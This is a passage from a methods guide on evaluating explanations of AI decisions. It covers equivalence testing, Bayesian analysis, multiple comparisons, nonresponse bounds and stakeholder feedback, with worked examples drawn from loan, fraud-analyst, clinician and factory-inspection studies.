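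The decision about when to stop collecting data is easy to overlook. Patra and Jha simulated studies of a nonexistent effect in which researchers checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. The researchers would have wrongly reported an effect in 37.6% of the studies, compared with only 2.2% using a method designed for repeated checking. A bank can therefore check its results every week if it chooses a suitable method beforehand.

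Patra and Jha also report that, in psychology, 96% of first hypotheses were supported in ordinary articles, compared with 44% in Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study plan before anyone knows the results. Researchers may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

A preregistered plan can commit researchers to publishing an analysis even if the result is inconvenient. Truss and colleagues, for example, had preregistered the first-pass comparison that weakened their own finding about trust. A plan does not guarantee a good design, though, and researchers can still misread the results. The final report should cover what *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* lists as essential, including the size of each group, how the researchers recruited and paid people, and the exact version of each statistical test.

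### How to read a null result

Suppose the bank finds that officers with the note score 0.05 standard deviations higher on a test of understanding than officers without it, and the difference is not significant. The note may have no effect large enough to matter, or the study may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test can distinguish between these possibilities.

The bank first sets a margin, here 0.3 standard deviations. It then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the effect is below +0.3 and one of whether it is above −0.3. If both are significant at the 5% level, the effect is too small to matter by the bank's own standard. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

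With *n* people per group, the standard error of the difference is √(2 ÷ *n*) standard deviations, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way. For 175 people that is 0.05 ± 0.18, and for 40 people it is 0.05 ± 0.37. Lakens describes four possible outcomes, which look like this with a margin of 0.3:

| Observed difference | People per group | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
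| 0.05 | 175 | −0.13 to 0.23 | Too small to matter |
| 0.05 | 40 | −0.32 to 0.42 | Undecided |
| 0.15 | 1,000 | 0.08 to 0.22 | Real, but too small to matter |
| 0.35 | 175 | 0.17 to 0.53 | Real, and possibly large enough to matter |

The first two studies observed the same difference and neither found a significant effect, but only the larger one gives the bank a reason to drop the note. The smaller one's results are compatible with the note being quite useful or slightly harmful. An equivalence test needs a few more people than an ordinary test. Lakens gives 191 per group for this margin, assuming that the true effect is zero.

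The egg study did not find a difference between two explanation formats, and its title presents this as proof that there is none. People needed an average of 1.72 attempts per perfect egg with the text and 1.47 with the list of rules. The researchers concluded that the format does not matter, but with 71 people per group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.06 to 0.56 attempts. The apparent benefit of having an explanation at all was about 0.8 attempts, so the format could matter a good deal.

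A better example is *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), in which 1,919 American job seekers chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random. A system that offered a "meaningful explanation" was 12.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that didn't, and a right to have a person review a rejection added 15.6 points. If people want a review only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes.

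Wang and colleagues announced in advance that they would treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible. As the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejected rose from 10% to 30%, the value of a review changed by less than that and also passed a stricter 3-point test. The value of an explanation passed only the 5-point test. Reporting several margins lets readers who disagree about what is negligible reach their own conclusions. The analysis also allowed for each person having made eight choices. Nobody received an explanation, so the experiment covers only people's wish for one.

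The choice of margin can decide the result, so researchers should settle on one. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, illustrate several methods with an imaginary trial of meditation for back pain. They choose the sample size by treating an effect of 0.3 standard deviations (about 4.5 mm on their 100 mm pain scale) as worthwhile. But they test for equivalence with a margin of 9 mm, the smallest change that patients notice, and by that standard the effect is too small to matter. Their interval runs from about −4.6 to 0.8 mm, so the same data would have been inconclusive with a margin of 4.5 mm.

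### The Bayesian alternative

An equivalence test controls how often researchers will be wrong in the long run, but it doesn't give the probability that this particular note is useful, which a manager would probably like to know. Bayesian methods can give that probability if she states beforehand how plausible she finds effects of different sizes. These judgements form her prior, which the analysis then updates with the data.

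If she starts with almost no opinion about the note's effect, the study with 175 people per group leaves a 1% chance that the note improves understanding by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and the study with 40 per group leaves a 13% chance. If she had instead expected a small effect, with a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, the 13% would fall to 3%. The smaller the study, the more the result depends on the prior, so she should report results for more than one prior.

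A Bayes factor instead measures how much better one hypothesis accounts for the data than another. Yurrita and colleagues used one to argue that human oversight had no effect on fairness ratings. In the imaginary back-pain trial, the data were 2.95 times as likely if meditation had no effect as if it worked about as well as earlier psychological treatments. Harms and Lakens consider this too weak to favour either hypothesis, although the equivalence test on the same data gave a clear result. The two results don't conflict, because the equivalence test ruled out effects above 9 mm, while the Bayes factor compared an effect of exactly zero with one particular range of alternatives. A different range would have produced a different Bayes factor.

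### Several outcomes

A study of the note might measure trust, understanding, reliance, fairness and the time officers take. The more outcomes it measures, the more likely one is to look promising by chance. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest protection is to name one main outcome in the plan and treat the others as secondary. If several matter equally, researchers can adjust for the number of tests. Suppose five outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.300. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by five and accepts only results below 0.01, so only the first passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It accepts the largest p-value that is within its limit and all the smaller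 ones, here the first three. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts.

This correction is unnecessary when the explanation must succeed on every outcome. The bank's hypothesis about officers is that they will approve fewer files with missed rent and no fewer clean files. Requiring both results makes false alarms rarer but success harder to detect. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, the chance of passing both is only 64%.

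Researchers also have to show equivalence separately for each outcome. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) used an equivalence margin of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. AI-written and AI-assisted articles were equivalent in credibility, expertise, quality and readability. For willingness to read such news in future, the difference was 0.15 points with a standard error of 0.12, so the result was inconclusive.

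### Differences between groups of people

To find out whether an explanation helps novices more than experts, researchers should test the difference between the two groups' gains. Instead, they often report that it helped novices but not experts because the effect was significant only for novices, which doesn't show that the effects differ. If novices gain 0.40 points and experts 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.15, only the novices' gain is significant. But the difference between the gains is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.21, which could easily be due to chance.

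Testing whether an explanation affects novices and experts differently takes a much larger sample than testing its overall effect. If half of the participants are novices, the difference between the two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between those effects therefore takes about 700 people per condition, compared with 175 for an overall effect of the same size. Most studies of explanations are far too small to detect such a difference.

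The chart study did find that people who seldom used explainability tools gained clearly more understanding and trust than people who used them often. They may have had more to learn, but frequent users also gave higher ratings from the start, and someone who starts at 5 out of 5 cannot report an improvement. Truss and colleagues also found that people who used AI more often gained more trust. The same pattern appeared for understanding (p = 0.020), but it was not significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Truss and colleagues label these analyses exploratory, so the findings are best treated as hypotheses for the next study.

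### When an explanation changes how people read the questionnaire

An officer who thinks the scoring model simply adds up points may rate her understanding of it at 5 out of 7. After reading the note, she understands the model better but also sees how much she doesn't know, so she now gives herself a 4. Her rating has fallen because the note has changed what she means by "understand". Health researchers call this a response shift. It can also raise ratings, when a fluent but empty text persuades people that there is little more to know.

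A randomised control group does not solve this problem, since only the officers who read the note change their standard. One partial remedy is to ask them afterwards to rate how well they understood the model before reading the note. If the officer now rates her earlier understanding as 2, she has gained two points by her current standard. But she has to remember how well she understood the model then, and she may exaggerate her progress.

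Another remedy is to have both groups rate the same fictional person. Say that Maria knows which facts the model uses but not how much each one counts. With these invented results, the note first seems to have done slight harm:

| Average rating of understanding (out of 7) | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' own understanding | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Maria's understanding | 4.5 | 3.5 |
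| Own rating minus Maria's | −0.1 | +0.7 |

Maria's knowledge is the same in both columns, so the one-point drop in her rating shows that officers with the note have become stricter. They rate their own understanding, relative to hers, 0.8 points higher than the other officers do. This comparison assumes that officers judge Maria and themselves by the same standard, which they may not.

It is safer to include some questions that have right answers, such as how the score would change if an applicant's debts were halved. The chart study had none, so its gain of 0.35 points could reflect better understanding, an easier standard or both.

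## Using stakeholder feedback as evidence

A quiz with right and wrong answers can only cover what the researchers thought to ask. If refused applicants avoid requesting a review because they think it will harm their credit record, questions about debts and income won't uncover the problem, but a comment from one applicant might.

Feedback is good at revealing what researchers overlooked. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, describe a tool that explains possible security flaws to the programmers who have to fix them. They first showed 20 people screenshots of single warnings, and learned that the explanations were too long and too vague about how to fix the flaw. Then they held a workshop where 19 people from industry and research tried the tool on real code. The main difficulty there was that people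 didn't know where to start, because a scan can produce hundreds of warnings. The first study could not have revealed this with any number of participants, because each saw one warning at a time.

Feedback can also suggest reasons for a measured result. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) found that medical experts' reliability ratings of an AI's explanations did not match the explanations the experts wrote themselves, which followed similar patterns. The researchers then discussed the results with the experts and asked why. Such answers are useful leads, but people who have just seen a puzzling result may invent a plausible reason for it.

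Feedback alone can't establish that an explanation caused a change. *EnRoute* (2026) describes an app for greener shopping whose users reported making fewer new purchases. The study had no control group, and the paper lists the season, the novelty of the app and the knowledge of being in a study as possible causes of some of the drop. Similarly, an applicant who says "the note helped me find the mistake" can't know whether she would have found it anyway.

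### Five sources of feedback

| Source | Who speaks | What researchers can learn | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | People willing to give up an hour | Needs and reasons nobody had thought of | Politeness, and questions that suggest an answer |
| Think-aloud sessions, where people voice their thoughts as they work | A few volunteers | What people read, skip or misread | People read more carefully when someone is watching |
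| Workshops | People whose organisations send them | Obstacles in daily work, and conflicts between roles | Senior or confident people sway the others |
| Ratings inside the product | Users with strong feelings and a moment to spare | Where and when satisfaction changes | Most users don't answer, and some rate the decision instead of the explanation |
| Complaint and appeal records | People who noticed a problem and pursued it | Real errors that someone can check | People whom the explanation misled or discouraged are missing |

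*Show me the evidence* changed its task after three think-aloud sessions, because people who had to decide whether a claim was true mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanations. The new task was to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and two further participants paid more attention to the AI. The change makes sense for an experiment about explanations, but a newsroom thinking of buying the system should take the first three sessions seriously, because its fact-checkers may not need the explanations if they have the evidence in front of them.

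Usage logs avoid some of the bias in ratings, because people don't have to volunteer an opinion. They can still be hard to interpret. In a later test by Johnson and colleagues, only 6 of 16 people with usable logs opened an optional detailed explanation. The researchers infer that the short version was usually enough, but some people may have skipped the details because they lacked time.

### What job-seekers and retirees wanted to know

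Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, asked 24 people with little or no experience of AI to vote on whether to adopt a system. Half considered an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work, which Austria's public employment service had planned to use. The others considered a wristband that detects falls by elderly people. Before voting, each person could question a researcher in two 15-minute periods. In the second period, they also had a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers.

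Participants asked 18 questions about why anyone wanted to introduce the system, a topic missing from the experts' list. Most of these questions came from the employment group. This is good evidence that the experts overlooked something stakeholders wanted to know. A list of factors and weights won't show a job-seeker whether the agency mainly wants to save money, or a loan applicant why her bank uses a model at all.

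The number of questions on each topic is less informative. Of the 388 questions that Schmude and colleagues counted, 187 were about technical matters such as the system's inputs, outputs and errors, but participants asked many of those only after receiving the list, which can create interest in a topic as well as reveal it. A lack of questions is no more reliable, since several people said afterwards that they were missing something important but couldn't say what.

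Answers sometimes changed people's minds. One participant called the employment algorithm "quite discriminatory" after learning that its "regional labour market" category also stood in for where people lived. But self-ratings were a poor guide to what people had learned. Four people rated their understanding higher after the explanations and six rated it lower, including one who said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Another participant justified a high rating by mentioning late-night television programmes about AI.

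Nine people became more confident in their vote. We can't tell whether the information or the conversation caused this, because there was no comparison group that voted after an equally long chat about something else. Some participants even asked the researcher what to think.

### Trusting the people who built the tool

In *eRollin' On Green*, Cech and Wagner (2019) studied a tool that showed people their carbon footprint. Residents of Aspern Seestadt, a new neighbourhood in Vienna, had helped a research laboratory design it. According to Atf and Lewis's summary of the study, participants valued the detailed explanations of the data, calculations and limitations, but the explanations barely affected their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted it mainly because researchers had built it rather than a company seeking a profit.

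A designer who sees only high trust ratings might credit the explanations for trust that comes from something else. This nearly happened in the security workshop. The six people who filled in its survey gave the explanations average trust ratings of 4.2 and 3.8 out of 5, but their comments indicated that they mostly trusted the established tools behind the explanations. The most experienced of the six gave the highest trust ratings and the lowest usefulness rating.

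The Vienna result has its own bias, because the participants were telling researchers that they trusted researchers. People who join such a project probably think well of universities already. A fairer test would show everyone the same tool, tell them at random that either a university or a company had built it, and give only half of each group the detailed explanations.

*Digital Contact Tracing* (2025) examined how both factors relate to trust in apps that warn people of possible exposure to an infection. Among the 46 people who received an explanation, those who understood it better were no more likely to trust the app. That fits the Vienna account, but in a sample this small even a correlation of 0.25 would not have been statistically significant.

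### The people who don't answer

Suppose 1,000 refused applicants see the bank's note, 100 of them answer the question "Did this explanation help you?", and 80 say yes. The bank might report that 80% of applicants found the note helpful, but it has heard from only a tenth of them. The true share could be anywhere from 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8%, if the note helped none of the other 900, to (80 + 900) ÷ 1,000 = 98%, if it helped them all.

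In general, if a share *r* of people answer and a share *p* of those say yes, the true share lies between

*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

The width of this range is 1 − *r*, whatever people answer. The usual margin of error, here about 8 points either side of 80%, doesn't account for the people who didn't reply, because it treats the 100 who did as a random sample. Even if reminders doubled the number of replies to 200, the range would still be 80 points wide.

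The bank could narrow the range by making assumptions. If it assumes that the silent applicants were no more likely to find the note helpful than those who answered, the top of the range falls from 98% to 80%, but the bottom stays at 8%. It will learn more by choosing a small number of people at random and trying hard to reach all of them. Here are two ways to do that, with invented results:

| What the bank does | Replies | Possible share helped | Range after allowing for chance |
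|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the voluntary answers | 80 of 100 say yes | 8% to 98% | 8% to 98% |
| Also phones a random 100 of the 900 who didn't answer | 80 reply, 28 say yes | 33% to 51% | 26% to 60% |
| Instead picks 100 of the 1,000 at random and pursues them | 90 reply, 36 say yes | 36% to 46% | 27% to 55% |

In the second row, between 28 and 48 of the 100 people phoned found the note helpful, depending on what the 20 who never replied thought. That scales up to 252 to 432 of 900 people, and adding the original 80 gives 332 to 512 out of 1,000. Either method shows that 80% was far too high. People may be more polite on the phone than on a web form, so the bank should ask the question the same way each time if it can.

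Even an exact figure would measure only how many people *say* the note helped. To estimate what the note changed, the bank needs a group without it and a question that both groups can answer, such as which item in their file they would check. Suppose the bank sends the note to 500 of 1,000 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 450 people in each group answer. Of those who answer, 225 people with the note (50%) and 180 without it (40%) name a sensible item.

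The note's effect on these applicants could be anywhere from −1 to +19 points, though the difference looks like 10. The true share is between 45% and 55% with the note and between 36% and 46% without it, and the uncertainty from missing answers in the two groups adds up. If only a tenth of each group had answered, the range would be 180 points wide and the comparison would be nearly useless. The bank's own records don't have this gap because they show whether each applicant asked for a review. The bank should use such records to measure the main outcome where it can, and use comments to interpret the result.

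### From comments to a hypothesis

Imagine the bank's note now reads: "Your debts are high for your income, and you have applied for credit four times in the past year." Forty applicants send comments. Two staff members independently sort them by what each applicant seems to believe or want, and by where the explanation process may have gone wrong.

| Typical comment | Comments of this kind | Possible fault |
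|---|---|---|
| "I can't risk another application on my record, so I'll leave it." | 14 | The applicant thinks a review counts as an application |
| "I never applied four times. Where did you get that?" | 8 | The note doesn't give the source of the data |
| "What counts as high?" | 7 | The note is too vague to check |
| "Twenty years a customer, and this is how you treat me." | 11 | Perhaps none, because the complaint is about the refusal |

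The categories should be concrete. When Johnson and colleagues had two people code the same four interviews, the coders agreed on 67% of passages about specific things, such as a particular feature, but on none of the passages about presentation, such as clarity or text length.

The eight people who dispute the number of applications may have found real errors, so the bank should check their files at once. The 14 comments in the first row suggest a specific misreading of the note, but the bank doesn't yet know how common it is, because people who wrote about something else or didn't write at all may have misread it the same way. The bank therefore asks a random sample of applicants whether a review counts as another application for credit, and 35% wrongly say yes.

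The suspected fault lies between the information and what applicants understand from it. The bank revises the note by adding, "Asking for a review is not an application and cannot lower your credit score", having first made sure that this is true. Before testing the new version, it writes down a prediction with three parts:

- No more than 10% of people who read the revised note will think a review counts as an application.
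- The share of wrongly refused people who appeal will be at least 10 percentage points higher than with the old note.
- The share of rightly refused people who appeal will rise by less than 5 points.

The bank then runs the mock-appeal experiment with new participants. The old note should also mention that applicants can ask for a review. Otherwise, the new note might do better only because it reminds them. If fewer people falsely believe that an appeal leaves a mark on their record but appeals don't increase, that fear was probably not what held most people back, and the bank can turn to the next group of comments.

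The 14 people who expressed the fear should not take part in the test. They wrote because they had this problem, so they will probably find a solution more useful than other applicants would. Some may also have since learned the truth from a friend or an adviser, and the bank would wrongly credit its new sentence for what they know.

### Two hypotheses put to the test

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) followed much the same process in *Explanation Navigator*. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. Each looked at three explanations of a fictional applicant's score: a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered it, the smallest changes that would have improved it, and curves showing how it would change if one factor changed.

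People generally understood what each explanation showed, but also drew conclusions it couldn't support. All nine used the curves to judge which factor had mattered most to the current score, although a steep curve doesn't show that. Putting the three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes, and neither did a chatbot that answered questions with a more suitable explanation.

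Xuan and colleagues suspected that people first needed to hear why the original explanation couldn't answer their question. They built a chatbot that told users why before supplying a suitable explanation, and tested it on 316 other people. After a practice phase, participants answered ten questions without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot explains the limits | Chatbot explains the limits and supplies another explanation |
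|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of contributions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

With the chart, the full chatbot raised accuracy on the four answerable questions from 67.6% to 80.4%, so people had not simply learned to reply "cannot tell" to everything. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that accuracy on the other six questions rose from about 37% to 73%.

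But no group used the earlier chatbot, which only supplied another explanation. The researchers left it out because it had not reliably helped the nine people they interviewed, but comparing the two chatbots needed an experiment. Participants with the full chatbot clearly did better than those without a chatbot, though they also spent about six minutes longer on the study. The full chatbot might have helped just as much without explaining the limits.

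Johnson and colleagues also used the feedback to produce a redesign that starts with a short summary and links the explanation to the programmer's own code. In a test with 24 people, usability ratings rose from 77.3 out of 100 for the previous version to 85.0 for the redesign, a significant difference. The share of flaws for which people proposed a correct fix rose from 19% to 41%, but the difference in the quality of the fixes was not significant (p = 0.069). Participants had only five warnings to work through with each version, so the test could not show whether the redesign helps someone who faces hundreds, which was the main complaint in the workshop.

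Trust hardly changed, and the researchers used interviews to find out why. They concluded that the links to the code made warnings easier to understand but not easier to believe. Only two people explicitly drew that distinction, while six said that such features increased their confidence. The conclusion may be right, but it still needs to be tested in another experiment.

### Does being satisfied count?

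If applicants say they are happy with an explanation, a bank might reasonably think it needs no further evidence. Langer and colleagues list "have satisfying systems" among their desiderata, and people are usually the best judges of whether they got what they wanted. An applicant who wanted a polite answer in plain English can tell whether she received one. If researchers overrule her because she failed their quiz, they replace her goal with theirs. People may also not read an explanation they dislike, however informative it is.

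Stakeholder feedback can be poor evidence because satisfaction questionnaires may measure enjoyment rather than learning. Shymanski and colleagues included the statement "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy using something that teaches them nothing. This may be why satisfaction failed to reflect the learning gains in their experiments. What people want can also change once they have part of it. In the model by Langer and colleagues, how well desiderata are satisfied affects the desiderata themselves. For example, an applicant who only wanted a reason may want to know whether it is true once she has it.

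The more serious objection is that she may lack the facts she needs to judge, for example if a soothing letter obscures the error in her file. Her approval should therefore count as satisfaction in itself only for things she can see, such as tone, length and courtesy, and not for whether the letter let her detect a mistake.

Researchers can get a better-informed opinion by asking twice. In a mock study, participants rate the letter when they receive it, and again after learning whether their refusal was correct and what the letter left out. Suppose that, among wrongly refused participants, the average rating of the soothing letter falls from 5.8 to 2.9 out of 7, while the average rating of an informative note rises from 4.9 to 5.6. The second ratings are better evidence of whether people got what they wanted. Rightly refused participants should also rate both texts two times, because anger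 at the bank's mistake may cause some of the drop.

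## Testing with real stakeholders and real decisions

A paid volunteer who judges invented loan applications on a website has no manager, no queue of other files and nothing to lose if the borrower defaults. Researchers call this kind of simplified exercise a proxy task. Its results are useful to a bank only if loan officers and applicants would respond to the explanation in much the same way as the volunteer.

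*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests into three kinds by how closely they resemble the real decision.

| Kind of test | In the loan case | What researchers gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people ("functionally grounded") | A program counts the factors in each note | Speed, low cost and no risk to anyone | Any direct evidence about people |
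| Lay people, simplified task ("human-grounded") | Online participants use the note to predict the model's score | Large samples and tight control | The officers' knowledge, workload and incentives |
| Intended users, real task ("application-grounded") | Officers use the note to decide on applications | A direct test of the note's purpose | Money, sample size and some control; mistakes may also harm applicants |

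Doshi-Velez and Kim think tests without people are most suitable when earlier experiments have already linked the measured property, such as brevity, to a benefit for people. They also accept such tests when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. Tests with lay people suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure.

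Good results on a proxy task may not carry over to the real one. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's success at predicting a model's output did not indicate how much the explanations would help them make decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that people rarely have to predict a model's output in real life. However, a refused applicant who finds an error in her file has to do almost exactly that to know whether the bank would have approved her without it. The same proxy task can therefore be a good test of contestability even if it is a poor test of reliance.

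### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

Two experiments with the same professional analysts show how much the design of a realistic test matters. The analysts reviewed purchases from an online retailer whose model scored each purchase for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approved low-risk purchases and rejected high-risk ones, so the analysts mostly saw the uncertain cases.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three analysts 1,300 of these purchases, chosen so that half were fraudulent. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the purchase details. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the last 900, they saw the score and an explanation from one of three methods: LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six factors that had most raised or lowered the score.

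Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases, 500 in each of seven conditions. This time, as in the analysts' normal work, 15% of the purchases were fraudulent and the analysts could refer doubtful ones to a senior colleague. Two added conditions used placebo explanations, which listed either random factors or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

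The researchers also changed the main measure from accuracy to the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as costing three times the purchase price. A wrongly blocked purchase had a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases were worth three times the price, so it cost 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
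|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| The same with SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| The same with LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| The same with random factors | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| The same with irrelevant factors | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

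In the 2021 experiment, the score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell to no better than chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, the score raised accuracy, but adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy or lost revenue, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts about 15 seconds slower. Real explanations also did no better than random ones.

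Amarasinghe and colleagues call this conclusion drastically different, partly because they say the earlier paper credited explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between the explanations and the score alone. The two experiments therefore disagree mainly about whether the score helps, and neither provides good evidence that the explanations help.

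The artificial fraud rate can change which condition looks best. In 2021, the analysts were more accurate with the purchase details alone than with LIME. If only 15% of purchases had been fraudulent, and the analysts had missed frauds and blocked honest purchases at the same rates as before, they would have been right about 77% of the time with the details alone and 80% with LIME.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of this work. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any condition of the 2022 experiment. Yet using the researchers' costs, and assuming fraudulent and honest purchases were of similar size, she would lose about 13% of possible revenue, more than was lost in any condition. Revenue is the better measure, but it would have been safer to set all its weights before the experiment. The researchers chose some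 of them afterward, when they consulted the analysts.

The analysts in the 2022 study were more confident when they had explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but revenue loss was also highest with LIME. A company that had asked only about confidence might have chosen LIME.

Both experiments showed the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the time the score appeared to save, though practice can't easily explain why the analysts became slower again when the explanations appeared. In 2022, the researchers also counted each referral to a senior colleague as ten extra minutes, so the fall in referrals from 5.9% to 2.2% would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

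Even the more realistic experiment differed from ordinary work. The analysts had fewer purchases to review than usual, and one found it much less stressful than the usual work. At least some of them checked the explanations against the data, which they might not have done on a busy day. They also got no feedback on their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was useful. The three analysts were the only experts available, and results from three people may not apply to others.

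### Hospital clinicians and biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the advice came from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. Randomly chosen clinicians also saw image explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

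The accuracy figures below come from adding the published changes to the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI.

| AI advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval is too wide to rule out an effect, but even at its upper end, clinicians would be about four points less accurate than with no AI.

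The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave clinicians a fair chance to notice the problem. An explanation that reveals a model's fault can still fail if the reader doesn't recognise the fault or doesn't know what to do about it.

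This experiment had the right participants but used written cases instead of patients. The written cases were less realistic, but they allowed the most important comparison, because no hospital could ethically give doctors deliberately biased advice about real patients. Tests of how people respond to bad advice will often have to use simulated decisions.

### What later healthcare studies measured

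Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases in May 2024 and found 274 papers that seemed relevant to healthcare applications. Only 82 met their criteria. They excluded 84 papers for having no user study and 39 for not evaluating the explanation. In 19 papers the AI was simulated, and in 18 the participants lacked relevant knowledge, as when people without medical training evaluate predictions about breast cancer. They also note that researchers still mostly measure understanding, trust and performance.

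A newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what such studies find. It examined 51 studies published up to November 2025, 33 of which involved ten or fewer clinicians. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 25 |
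| Clinicians trust the AI or feel confident | 33 | 24 |
| Clinicians make better decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians find the explanation useful | 22 | 20 |
| Clinicians avoid following wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

Explanations did worst on the outcome that matters most for safety, which researchers also measured least often. The other figures are probably too favourable. The review counts any rise in trust as positive, whether or not the AI deserved it. It also counts a study of 35 neurosurgeons among the 23 positive results for decision-making. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI advice, and 88.5% with advice and explanations. The explanations therefore added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

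Only four of the 51 studies took place in clinical care, and their results conflict. Ud Din and colleagues report that emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received AI readings of chest X-rays with heatmaps, but a system for grading narrowed neck arteries improved diagnosis at three centres. In both cases, clinicians received the AI's output and explanations together, and the review does not separate their effects. It found no randomised controlled trial of explanations in clinical care.

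Some recent results are weaker than they look. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists examined 912 scans, first without heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already seen every scan once before they got the heatmaps, so they might have improved even without them.

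The test setting can also make experts perform worse than usual. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students used their own devices and saw one image at a time, although radiographers normally compare all of a patient's images on suitable screens. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers expected. An explanation may seem more valuable in such a test than in a clinic, where people make fewer mistakes.

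One of the strongest positive results comes from the manufacturing experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, where heatmaps greatly reduced errors. The participants were 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, who had an average of 13.8 years' experience and knew both the products and the inspection task. The researchers recruited all 56 people available on the shift, but lost six who did not finish on time and excluded two for obvious misbehaviour.

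Explanations helped these inspectors but not the fraud analysts, perhaps because a heatmap shows an inspector where to look for a defect, and she can then see whether it is there. The fraud explanations mostly pointed to facts that were already on the analysts' screens and that did not settle whether a purchase was fraudulent. If this is right, explanations should help most where people can quickly check them. Researchers could test this by giving analysts explanations with and without a simple way to verify each factor.

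### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so some researchers have used language models as simulated participants. The results are promising enough for pilot studies. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs (2024)* repeated an earlier user study of two kinds of explanation and reproduced most of its conclusions, although the results varied between models.

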